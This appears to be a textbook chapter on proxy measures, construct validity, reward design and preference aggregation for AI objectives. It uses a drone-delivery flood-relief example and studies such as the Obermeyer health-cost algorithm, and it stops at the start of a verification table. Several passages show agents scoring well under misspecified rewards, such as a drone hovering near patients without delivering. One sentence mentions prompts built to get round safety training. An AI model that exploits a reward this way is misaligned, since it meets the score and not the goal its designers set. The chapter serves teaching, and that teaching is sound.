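The comparison of plans A, B and C assumed that someone knew how many people in each district needed medicine, but nobody would know this after a real flood. A drone's camera cannot show who needs medicine, so the planners would count something they can observe, such as requests sent through a phone app. Any weight or floor in the objective function would then apply to requests, even if the engineers had named the variable "need". Gradient Institute warns that a system pursuing a proxy may be indifferent to the real goal or even work against it.

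Most values enter an objective through measures of things that cannot be observed directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the social science term "construct" for such things, including need, risk and teaching quality, which people can describe but have to infer from something else. The inference rests on assumptions, and so does measuring something as simple as height. Someone has to decide whether shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Measurement bias can also arise when errors differ between groups. For example, men exaggerate their height on dating websites more often than women do, and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would still overstate the difference between the sexes.

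Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) point out in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that research on optimisation mostly assumes quantities are well defined and measurable. Their example is a delivery company that assumes its trucks always travel the same distance on a gallon of fuel, so that it does not have to measure the effects of speed and traffic lights. Drone planners make a similar assumption when they give every battery a fixed range, which could strand a drone that meets a headwind.

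### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test–retest reliability, which means that measuring an unchanged thing twice gives the same result. They cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whose score on a measure based on pupils' test results rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

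Britain's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period, so payments of £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April could fall in the same period and look like a monthly wage of £2,000. The developers might have caught this by moving the start of the period and checking whether the claimant's calculated income changed.

A reliable measure can still be wrong. If most people in South don't have the app, the count of requests will be too low every day. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds, each of which suggests a question for the relief team.

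| Kind of validity | Question | What the team might find about app requests |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | South sends half as many requests as North, though the flood hit both equally hard |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | A request does not record when the person's medicine will run out |
| Convergent | Does it agree with well-tested measures of the same thing? | Clinic lists show as many patients in South as in North |
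| Discriminant | Does it vary with things it should not depend on? | Among equally ill people, those with newer phones send more requests |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to calculate it? | Requests do not predict where people fall ill from missed doses |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Older people usually need more medicine but send fewer requests |
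| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Parcels go mainly to people with phones |

Content validity also depends on how the team understands the construct. "Need" could cover everyone without medicine, or only those who would suffer serious harm without it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible, are really disputes about values, so better data would not settle them.

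A check for convergent validity can be falsely reassuring if the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so agreement with other tools that rely on arrests would be weak evidence that it predicts crime. Similarly, the relief team would learn little from comparing app requests with text messages, because both require a working phone.

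These ideas are decades old in psychology and education, but according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity still gets limited attention when people evaluate AI systems.

### When cost stood in for illness

A well-known example of a harmful proxy comes from American health care. Many hospitals give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose who receives it. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year.

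The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. Since benefit is hard to predict, the designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and then used predicted medical costs for the next year as the measure of need.

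The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147, and care for White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

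The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treated Black patients could have reduced the care they received. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs, as the manufacturer had done, could not solve this, because an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate the needs of any group that receives less care for the same illness.

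To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so an auditor who compared 17.7% with 12%, without accounting for illness, might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

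The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

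Each target was defensible, but the choice between them nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together with the researchers, it replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

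The replication makes it unlikely that the disparity was limited to one hospital. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients' illnesses more often went undiagnosed, the true disparity was larger than the study found. The study also measured whom the algorithms would select, not whether the patients' health improved as a result. Its figures describe one product as it worked in the 2010s.

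### What later studies found about targets

When a team has no better target than a proxy such as cost, giving the model less information may help, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. The one in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer crimes to build up that record, and so may be less likely to commit another, but more likely to be caught. Including the neighbourhood would improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime.

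In general, they recommend excluding an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Of two models that predicted future costs, the one that used only patients' current health identified more people who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year than the one that also used past costs and demographic details. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The data imitate the same hospital's patients, so this is not independent evidence of the original disparity. The rule also requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the team must either assume or measure for a sample of people.

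That sample may not have to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets using 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, who made up 3% of those available. It reports that this was enough to identify the least biased target, the one that distorted need least for either group.

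Collecting more of the same data is less promising. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), wrongly recording some of a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes as negative made models more unfair than having too few examples from that group did.

Experts can also restrict what a model considers. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this approach on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. The researchers treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's. When the average shift was 2.5 points each way, a model trained to predict the altered scores from general-purpose numerical summaries of the applications put almost no women in its top 20%. Gender was not an input, but a model could infer it from the summaries almost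 perfectly. The researchers then had language models score each application on hundreds of expert-defined criteria, such as past coursework, and based the predictions on those scores instead. This reduced the gap between men and women and improved the quality of those selected. Since the researchers created the bias themselves, the method may work less well on real prejudice, which can also affect the criteria.

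### Counting requests from a phone app

Suppose new landing sites let the drones split 450 deliveries between North and South in any proportion. Each district still has 500 people in need, but the planners don't know this. The app reaches 80% of those in need in North and 40% in South, so the planners receive 400 requests from North and 200 from South.

If they divide the deliveries in proportion to requests, North gets 300 and South gets 150. The app shows that the fleet has met 75% of requests in each district, but it has reached 60% of the people in need in North and 30% in South. The plan therefore fails both the 40% floor for each district and the limit of 10 percentage points on the gap between them, but an assessor who relied on the app's figures would confirm that it met both.

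The correction is to divide requests by coverage:

estimated need = requests ÷ share of people in need whom the app reaches

This gives 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500 people in need in North and 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 in South. Each district then receives 225 deliveries, enough for 45% of its people in need, as under plan B.

The planners must also estimate coverage, and their estimate may be wrong. The table shows the result if they are right about North but wrong about South, where true coverage is 40%.

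| Estimated coverage in South | Estimated need in South | Deliveries to North and South | Real need met in North and South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 625 | 200 and 250 | 40% and 50% |
| 40% | 500 | 225 and 225 | 45% and 45% |
| 50% | 400 | 250 and 200 | 50% and 40% |
| 60% | 333 | 270 and 180 | 54% and 36% |
| 80% | 250 | 300 and 150 | 60% and 30% |

Any estimate from 32% to 50% leads to a plan that meets both the floor and the limit on the gap, so a rough figure is enough. An estimate of 80% assumes that the app works equally well everywhere, which is the same as making no correction. If the planners overestimate coverage in both districts by the same proportion, the split stays correct, but they will overstate how much of the need they have met.

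The correction also requires somebody to go and find the people the app has missed, because the formula only estimates how many there are. South is due 225 parcels, but only 200 people there have sent a request, so at least 25 parcels must go to people whose names and addresses the planners don't have. If the fleet serves everyone on the list first, nearly all of those without the app will still get nothing.

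Delivery records will not reveal them either, because the fleet learns whether someone needed a parcel only if it delivers one. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, where an outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision selected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in medicine, where doctors may confirm a disease only in the patients they chose to test. Planners could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, errors in the model's predictions then distort the measured fairness.

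### Recording when a measure holds

Whether a proxy is valid depends on where and why people use it. Medical cost is what an insurer should predict when it sets next year's budget, and it would be a better guide to illness if everyone had equal access to care. "Days worked in the past three years" may be a reasonable measure of job stability for many applicants, but *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that it penalises women who took maternity leave. Physical instruments can have this problem too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, vary in accuracy across racial groups, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*.

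Conditions can also change during a mission. Suppose phone batteries in South run down and the app's coverage falls from 40% to 20%. The planners now receive only 100 requests. If they still divide by 0.4, they estimate that 250 people need medicine and send South 150 parcels, the same number as before they made any correction. They might even mistake the drop in requests for success.

The team should therefore record the conditions alongside the measure. For the app, the team could write that requests stand for people without medicine, that volunteers estimated coverage on Monday, and that the estimate holds only while the phone masts in both districts have power. The team should also list the people the app is likely to miss, such as those without phones or too ill to use one. *ProbLog4Fairness* goes further and expresses the source of the bias as explicit rules with probabilities. One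 rule here would be that a person in need in South sends a request with probability 0.4. An assessor can question that number but might never notice an assumption hidden in the code.

Some conditions can become SLEEC rules, so that software responds when they fail:

```
when MastFailure then RepeatCoverageSurvey within 12 hours
```

The rule would not help if phones ran out of power while the masts kept working. A daily comparison with the number of patients at each clinic might catch that.

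### Several measures, surveys and ranges

One remedy is to use several proxies with different weaknesses. Pharmacy records from before the flood don't depend on phones, although they leave out people who have just fallen ill. If the records show equal numbers of patients in the two districts while North sends twice as many requests, the planners know that something is wrong. They then have to work out why the measures disagree, perhaps by drawing a causal graph of what influences each one. Averaging the two would not fix the problem, because North's share of the deliveries would be halfway between two-thirds and one-half, and South would receive about 188 parcels, enough for only 37.5% of its people in need. An assessor, who could previously check a single count against the app's log, now has to examine two sources and the planners' reasons for combining them as they did.

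Asking people directly is often better. Volunteers could visit 150 randomly chosen people in need in South and ask whether they had used the app. If 40% said yes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 47%, well within the range that leads to an acceptable plan. But volunteers who visit only homes near passable roads may meet more people with working phones. If they found 60% coverage, South would receive 180 parcels and fall below the floor. The assessor has to check how the volunteers chose whom to visit, which is harder to reconstruct afterwards than a calculation.

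Surveys don't guarantee equal treatment either. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models in identifying patients* examined ways to find emergency patients who needed help with social problems. Even the predictive models that used patients' survey answers were more likely to miss people in need from certain racial and ethnic groups. More detailed questions also reduce privacy, and Gradient Institute notes that collecting extra health data can make people less willing to use a service.

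The planners could also keep the whole range from the survey instead of choosing one number. If coverage in South is between 33% and 47%, between 426 and 606 people there need medicine. Sending 245 parcels to South and 205 to North would meet the 40% floor in both districts anywhere in that range. The assessor can check this by testing both ends of the range, but a dozen uncertain quantities would give her thousands of combinations to test.

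Working with a range can also reveal a conflict that doesn't appear with a single estimate. If coverage is exactly 40%, an equal split satisfies both the floor and the limit on the gap. But across the whole range, the planners must send South at least 243 parcels to guarantee the floor and no more than 230 to guarantee the limit on the gap. No plan can do both, so the coordinator has to decide which guarantee matters more or pay for a larger survey.

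## Setting the trade-offs from people's preferences

Once a team has chosen its measures, it still has to decide how much each matters relative to the others. Suppose the shortest route to South passes over a crowd waiting at a bridge, and avoiding the crowd uses so much battery power that the fleet makes fewer deliveries. If the coordinator wants an absolute ban on flying over crowds, the engineers can write it as a constraint. But if she would accept one such flight for enough extra deliveries, someone has to find out how many deliveries would be enough.

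### Trial and error

Most engineers set these numbers by trial and error. They pick some weights, train a system, watch what it does and adjust. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found the same in every self-driving paper it reviewed.

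That survey applied eight simple checks to published driving rewards and found "near-universal flaws". One check works out how much risk a reward function tolerates. A car can crash, stay parked or arrive safely. If p is the chance of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

where G is the total reward for each outcome. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example with 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The equation then gives p = 5/6, so a car that maximises this reward should set off even if it will crash on nearly one trip in six. Someone who would accept no more than one crash in 100,000 trips would have to set the penalty at about a million points.

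Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres driven per collision, which people can judge more easily than a penalty in points. Only two of the published rewards had passed a simpler check, that a crash scores lower than staying parked, and the risk check revealed problems in both. The survey covers driving research from several years ago, but engineers can still use the risk check on any new reward.

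Experts make such mistakes even on small problems. Booth and colleagues gave 30 of them a simulated world in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and asked them to write a reward that would keep it fed. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert wanted. Most experts had judged how good each situation was on its own, whereas a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. For example, an engineer might give a drone 1 point for a delivery and 0.5 for each minute near a patient, since being near is better than being far away. A drone that hovers for three minutes and leaves with its parcel earns 1.5 points, which is more than a drone that delivers immediately would earn.

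### Scoring a reward against a person's choices

It would help to know how well a reward matches someone's judgement before training anything. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, does this by comparing two rankings of the same outcomes, one from a person and one from the reward. It uses a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

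P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other.

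Suppose we add a fourth option to the driving example, a car with a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A cautious owner would rather leave the car parked but would rank the other five pairs the same way as the reward, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient counts every pair equally, even though the one disputed pair determines whether a dangerous car goes out on the road. A fairly high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward is safe to use.

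The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient may still be a useful guide. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could see how their weights scored pairs of video clips that an expert had already compared, and six could also see the coefficient. Systems trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and one perfect reward and four useless ones would produce the same 20% and standard error. Setting the weights was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

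### From a mission to weights in three steps

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes replacing the guessing with a procedure that turns a task described in ordinary language into a weighted sum.

People first ask Keeney's question, why each objective matters, to find the fundamental ones. For instance, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". They then choose a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds. Shi and Knox's suggested measure for collisions, peak acceleration, is unconvincing because a car could knock over a cyclist without slowing down much.

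The second step shortens the list of measures, because some are expensive and others are redundant. The team draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A measure counts as covered if the team selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose the relief team wants to avoid spoiled insulin, and the graph shows two causes, flight time and time in the sun after landing. Testing vials in a laboratory costs 10 units, logging flight times costs 1, and recording when someone collects each parcel costs 3. The team can cover spoilage for 4 units by measuring both causes instead of testing vials.

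For larger graphs, software treats the arrows as pipes that carry water from the root causes to the outcomes, then finds the cheapest set of measures that would block every route. This is a standard problem that computers can solve quickly.

Errors in the graph carry over into the reward. If insulin also overheats inside the drone and the graph omits that link, the reward will omit it too. If a team in Keeney's truck example drew distance as the only cause of public exposure, the software could keep distance, which is easy to measure, and drop exposure, the reason distance mattered. Shi and Knox assume that people can determine the causes, and they offer a rougher method for cases where some links or costs are unclear. Even with a correct graph, replacing outcomes with their causes partly reverses the first step, which moved from means to ends.

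The third step sets the weights by asking someone to choose between pairs of hypothetical outcomes. Each answer rules out the weights that would have given the opposite answer. With several measures, the remaining weights form a multidimensional region, and the software picks a question that cuts through its middle. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures, and only slowly with the precision required.

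### Six questions about a crowd

With only two measures, engineers can narrow the range of possible weights by hand. Suppose the drones' reward is the number of deliveries minus w for each flight over a crowd, and the engineers believe that w is between 0 and 64. They repeatedly ask the coordinator whether she would accept one flight over a crowd in return for some number of extra deliveries, each time using the midpoint of the remaining range as that number.

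| Extra deliveries offered | Answer | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Accept | 0 to 32 |
| 16 | Accept | 0 to 16 |
| 8 | Refuse | 8 to 16 |
| 12 | Refuse | 12 to 16 |
| 14 | Accept | 12 to 14 |
| 13 | Accept | 12 to 13 |

Six answers narrow a range of 64 to a range of 1, and ten more would narrow it about a thousandfold. This is far more efficient than adjusting weights 44 times, if the coordinator never makes a mistake.

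Suppose she is tired and accepts the offer of 8 by accident. The range becomes 0 to 8, and the next offers are 4, 6 and 7. She correctly refuses all three, and the engineers conclude that w is between 7 and 8. The fleet would then fly over a crowd for 8 extra deliveries, when she wanted at least 13. The engineers don't discover the mistake because the procedure never asks about anything the earlier answers have settled, so her answers never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but one extra question about 10 deliveries would have exposed the mistake, because she would have refused 10 after accepting 8.

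If she answers each question wrongly one time in ten, she has a 53% chance of getting all six right. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 84%, assuming her mistakes are independent. They may not be, since someone who has misunderstood a question may misunderstand it again.

If a coordinator thinks no number of deliveries could justify the flight, she will refuse every offer, and the procedure will put w between 63 and 64. But with any finite w, enough deliveries in one day could outweigh her objection. The engineers should therefore let her reject the trade altogether, and use a constraint if she does.

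The procedure also assumes that trade-off rates are constant. If the coordinator accepts one flight for 13 deliveries, the reward implies that she would accept five for 65, but she might think that five flights over the same people are much more than five times as bad as one. No question in the table tests this. No weighted sum of the two districts' shares selects plan B either. Shi and Knox handle such problems by putting the complexity into the measures. For example, the engineers could add the share served in the worse-off district as a separate measure. Plan B reaches 50 fewer people than plan A but serves 35 percentage points more of the worse-off district, so it scores higher if each point is worth more than about 1.4 people served. The coordinator can answer a question about that rate only once someone has thought of the measure.

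*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether non-experts can complete the three steps or whether the resulting rewards lead to good behaviour.

### Comparing outcomes that never happened

Another advantage of asking about invented outcomes is that no system has to behave badly for people to see it and object. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a method built on this idea, called EARS, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. One copy of a language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. The two discuss the task and write a small set of measures as code, with a guess at the likely range of each.

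EARS then generates outcomes by picking values from those ranges and shows them in pairs to a labeller, who chooses one from each pair. To make the choice easier, the outcomes in a pair differ in at most two measures. EARS picks the pairs that the answers so far leave most in doubt.

The researchers used simulators for three tasks: setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars in highway traffic. For each task, they used two existing reward functions as targets to represent what a stakeholder really wants. Under one pandemic target, having 1% of the population critically ill is as bad as the strictest lockdown, which is as bad as changing the restrictions by one level five times. They measured success by the alignment coefficient between the target and the learned reward on 500 simulated runs.

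They compared EARS with asking Gemini 3 to write the reward function from the kind of description a careful official might give. The description for that pandemic target reads, "Public health is the priority, but not at any cost", which doesn't specify how much to sacrifice for public health, so the model has to fill that in. In the table, Gemini 3 was also the labeller for EARS, using the same descriptions.

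| Target | Gemini 3 writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second target | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, first target | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, second target | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, second target | 0.94 | 0.95 |

These are averages of three runs, and some scores varied widely between runs. EARS helped most where the direct method did badly, but on the first traffic target the direct method scored only 0.27 and EARS did worse. More detailed descriptions didn't reliably help the direct method. On the first insulin target, it scored 0.21 even with a description based on the target's own code.

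EARS scored only 0.32 on the first pandemic target, which also penalises tightening restrictions while infections are low, even when Gemini 3 labelled the pairs using the more detailed description. When the labels came from a simulated labeller based on the target itself, with some random errors, EARS scored 0.73. The gap suggests that Gemini 3's labelling limited the score, although EARS also calculated the weights differently in the two tests. The 0.73 may overstate how well EARS works, because the researchers fitted the simulated labeller to the same 500 runs they used to score the result.

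No person labelled any of the pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about invented outcomes, some of which could never happen. The test with simulated errors also used 2,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, the coordinator would need more than five hours to label them during a flood.

### What people's answers reveal

Learning methods that allow for mistakes usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two options, the chance that someone chooses the first is

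P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The chance of choosing the first option is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first is 1 point higher and 95% if it is 3 points higher. Suppose the coordinator values a delivery at 0.5 points and a flight over a crowd at −6.25 points, so 12.5 deliveries would make up for the flight. An offer of 8 deliveries in return for the flight is then worth −2.25 points to her, and the model predicts that she will accept it by mistake about 10% of the time. Software looks for the weights that make all her answers together most likely, so her other answers can outweigh one mistake, but she has to answer more questions.

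If someone chooses A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that they will choose A over C nine times out of ten. People don't always choose this way. In 1969, Tversky offered participants gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some chose the larger prize when two gambles were similar but the better chance when they were far apart, so their choices went in a circle. No set of rewards can represent such choices. Tversky had selected participants who seemed prone to this, and later researchers have disputed how common true circles are.

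People may also judge clips by something other than total reward. Suppose one clip shows a drone flying towards a clinic, another shows it flying away, and both end before any delivery. The rewards are equal, so a model based on total reward predicts an even split, but most people would presumably choose the first. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others, 2022) found that a model based on regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available, fitted people's choices better. Software that assumes people add up rewards may therefore learn to reward flying towards clinics instead of delivering to them.

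Hatgis-Kessell and others (2025) later found that training people, or showing them the quantity a model assumes they care about, brought their answers closer to that model. This makes the answers easier to use, but it also means the engineers have influenced the preferences they are measuring. The wording of a question can also influence preferences, as Tversky and Kahneman showed by describing a disease programme in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Some philosophers doubt that preferences are the right basis for an objective at all.

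### When stakeholders disagree

So far, the coordinator has answered alone. If the residents answer too, averaging the answers can produce a policy that suits nobody. Suppose the engineers ask how many minutes of delay to other deliveries people would accept to reach one more patient. Half say 2 minutes and half say 60, so the average is 31. The fleet will then accept a delay of 20 minutes, which the first group thinks is far too long, and refuse one of 40 minutes, which the second group thinks is worthwhile.

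Majority voting also has problems. Suppose three people rank three plans. Plan A favours North, plan B treats North and South equally, and plan C favours South.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident of North | A | B | C |
| A resident of South | B | C | A |
| A logistics officer who wants to reach the most people and finds South easier to supply | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer plan A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever plan the coordinator chooses, a majority would prefer another.

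In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered every method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. No method can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
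- No single person's ranking always prevails.

A team can still make group decisions if it gives up one of the theorem's conditions. It can give up the first if people's preferences follow a pattern. With minutes of delay, most people have an ideal number and like other numbers less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median answer then never loses a majority vote to any other. If five people say 2, 2, 5, 60 and 60, the median is 5 and the mean is 25.8. If one person exaggerates from 60 to 600, the mean rises to 133.8 but the median stays at 5. The median is therefore better than the mean for choosing a single number. It doesn't help with the three plans, because the logistics officer prefers both extremes to the middle.

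Giving up the third condition allows methods such as the Borda count, which gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose three residents rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 6, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result.

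The four conditions also apply only to methods that use rankings. If people can say how strongly they feel, and those strengths can be compared between people, adding them up avoids Arrow's result. Comparing them is difficult because "very important" from a nurse may not mean the same as "very important" from a pilot, and people have a reason to exaggerate. The coordinator could also decide alone, which gives up the fourth condition. This is easiest to justify if she has a public mandate and has heard what the residents think.

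### Disagreement hidden in the data

Engineers who train a reward on many people's comparisons are aggregating preferences, even if they never discuss how. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when answers depend on information the software lacks, such as who is answering, standard preference learning ranks options by something like the Borda count. They call this missing information hidden context.

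Suppose 55% of the people who answer live in North, perhaps because more phones work there. Everyone thinks plan B is nearly as good as the plan that favours their own district. The table gives their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, which we assume is comparable between people.

| Plan | North (55% of answers) | South (45% of answers) | Average satisfaction | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
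| A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 55% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 45% |

Plan B has by far the highest average satisfaction, but A wins the most comparisons, so a standard reward model ranks A first. The comparisons record that someone in North prefers A to B, but not that the difference is small. If the engineers correct for the phones so that each district counts equally, every plan wins half its comparisons, and the data no longer provide a reason to choose one plan over another.

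The model also misrepresents the disagreement. Everyone has a strong view on A and C, but the model treats a 55% majority as a sign that everyone finds the two options almost equally good and sometimes picks the wrong one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A and C could then get wide ranges and B a narrow one. The engineers would see that people disagree, and a cautious system could choose B. In an experiment with language models, they trained reward models on some comparisons about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Choosing cautiously from the learned ranges made the reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round safety training. Recording who gave each answer is simpler, if people are willing to say.

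Luise Ge and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that, when a weighted sum is fitted to a divided group, the Bradley–Terry method can also rank one option above another even though everybody prefers the second. This breaks Arrow's second condition, which hardly anyone would want to give up. The software has only a few weights to adjust, so fitting many disputed comparisons may make it get a unanimous one wrong. Engineers can look for this by listing the comparisons on which everyone agrees and checking that the final reward ranks those options the same way.

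### Proposals for deciding as a group

One approach models each person's preferences separately and combines them only when a decision is needed. In the WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should distribute food, partly by choosing between pairs of recipients. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants could examine their own models, so they could object if one misrepresented them, but the result still depended on who took part.

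In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward for each group and then maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. With the figures above, it would choose B, because A and C each leave one district at 0. The method strongly protects minorities, but a group can exploit it by claiming to hate every option except its favourite.

Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, wants software to combine everyone's preferences into one best answer. Many engineering methods instead leave people to choose from a set of options, none of which is beaten on every objective by any other. Wolfert argues that this leaves the decision unmade. In his method, each participant states how much they like each level of a measure and how much weight that measure should have. Software then looks for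 the feasible design with the highest combined preference. He illustrates the method with an offshore installation and the allocation of ships to jobs.

The method can represent people who want opposite things from the same measure, and people who want a moderate amount of something. A resident might like two flights a day over her street, because they bring medicine, but not twenty. A weight on the number of flights can't represent that preference. Wolfert also objects to converting everything into money, because prices already contain somebody's judgement of what things are worth.

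He goes too far in requiring a unique answer for a valid group decision. The software will produce one even when the group is deeply divided, and participants may take it for agreement. Someone must also decide how much each participant counts when the preferences are combined. If the relief team counts every respondent equally, North has more influence because more of its phones work. Counting each district equally instead gives a resident of a small district more influence than a resident of a large one. The team should settle this with the residents before it runs the software, while nobody knows which plan the choice will favour.

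## Verifying that a system meets its specification

Once the coordinator has settled the trade-offs, the engineers can check the fleet against the finished specification. "Verified" can mean anything from proved mathematically to supported by documents that reviewers found convincing. The table shows how four kinds of check, listed roughly from strongest to weakest, apply to the requirement that no drone ever drop a parcel on anyone.

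| Check | What the team could claim | What the claim takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over all behaviours of a model | The control software never orders a release while the camera reports a person below | The model matches the real software, and the camera reports everyone |
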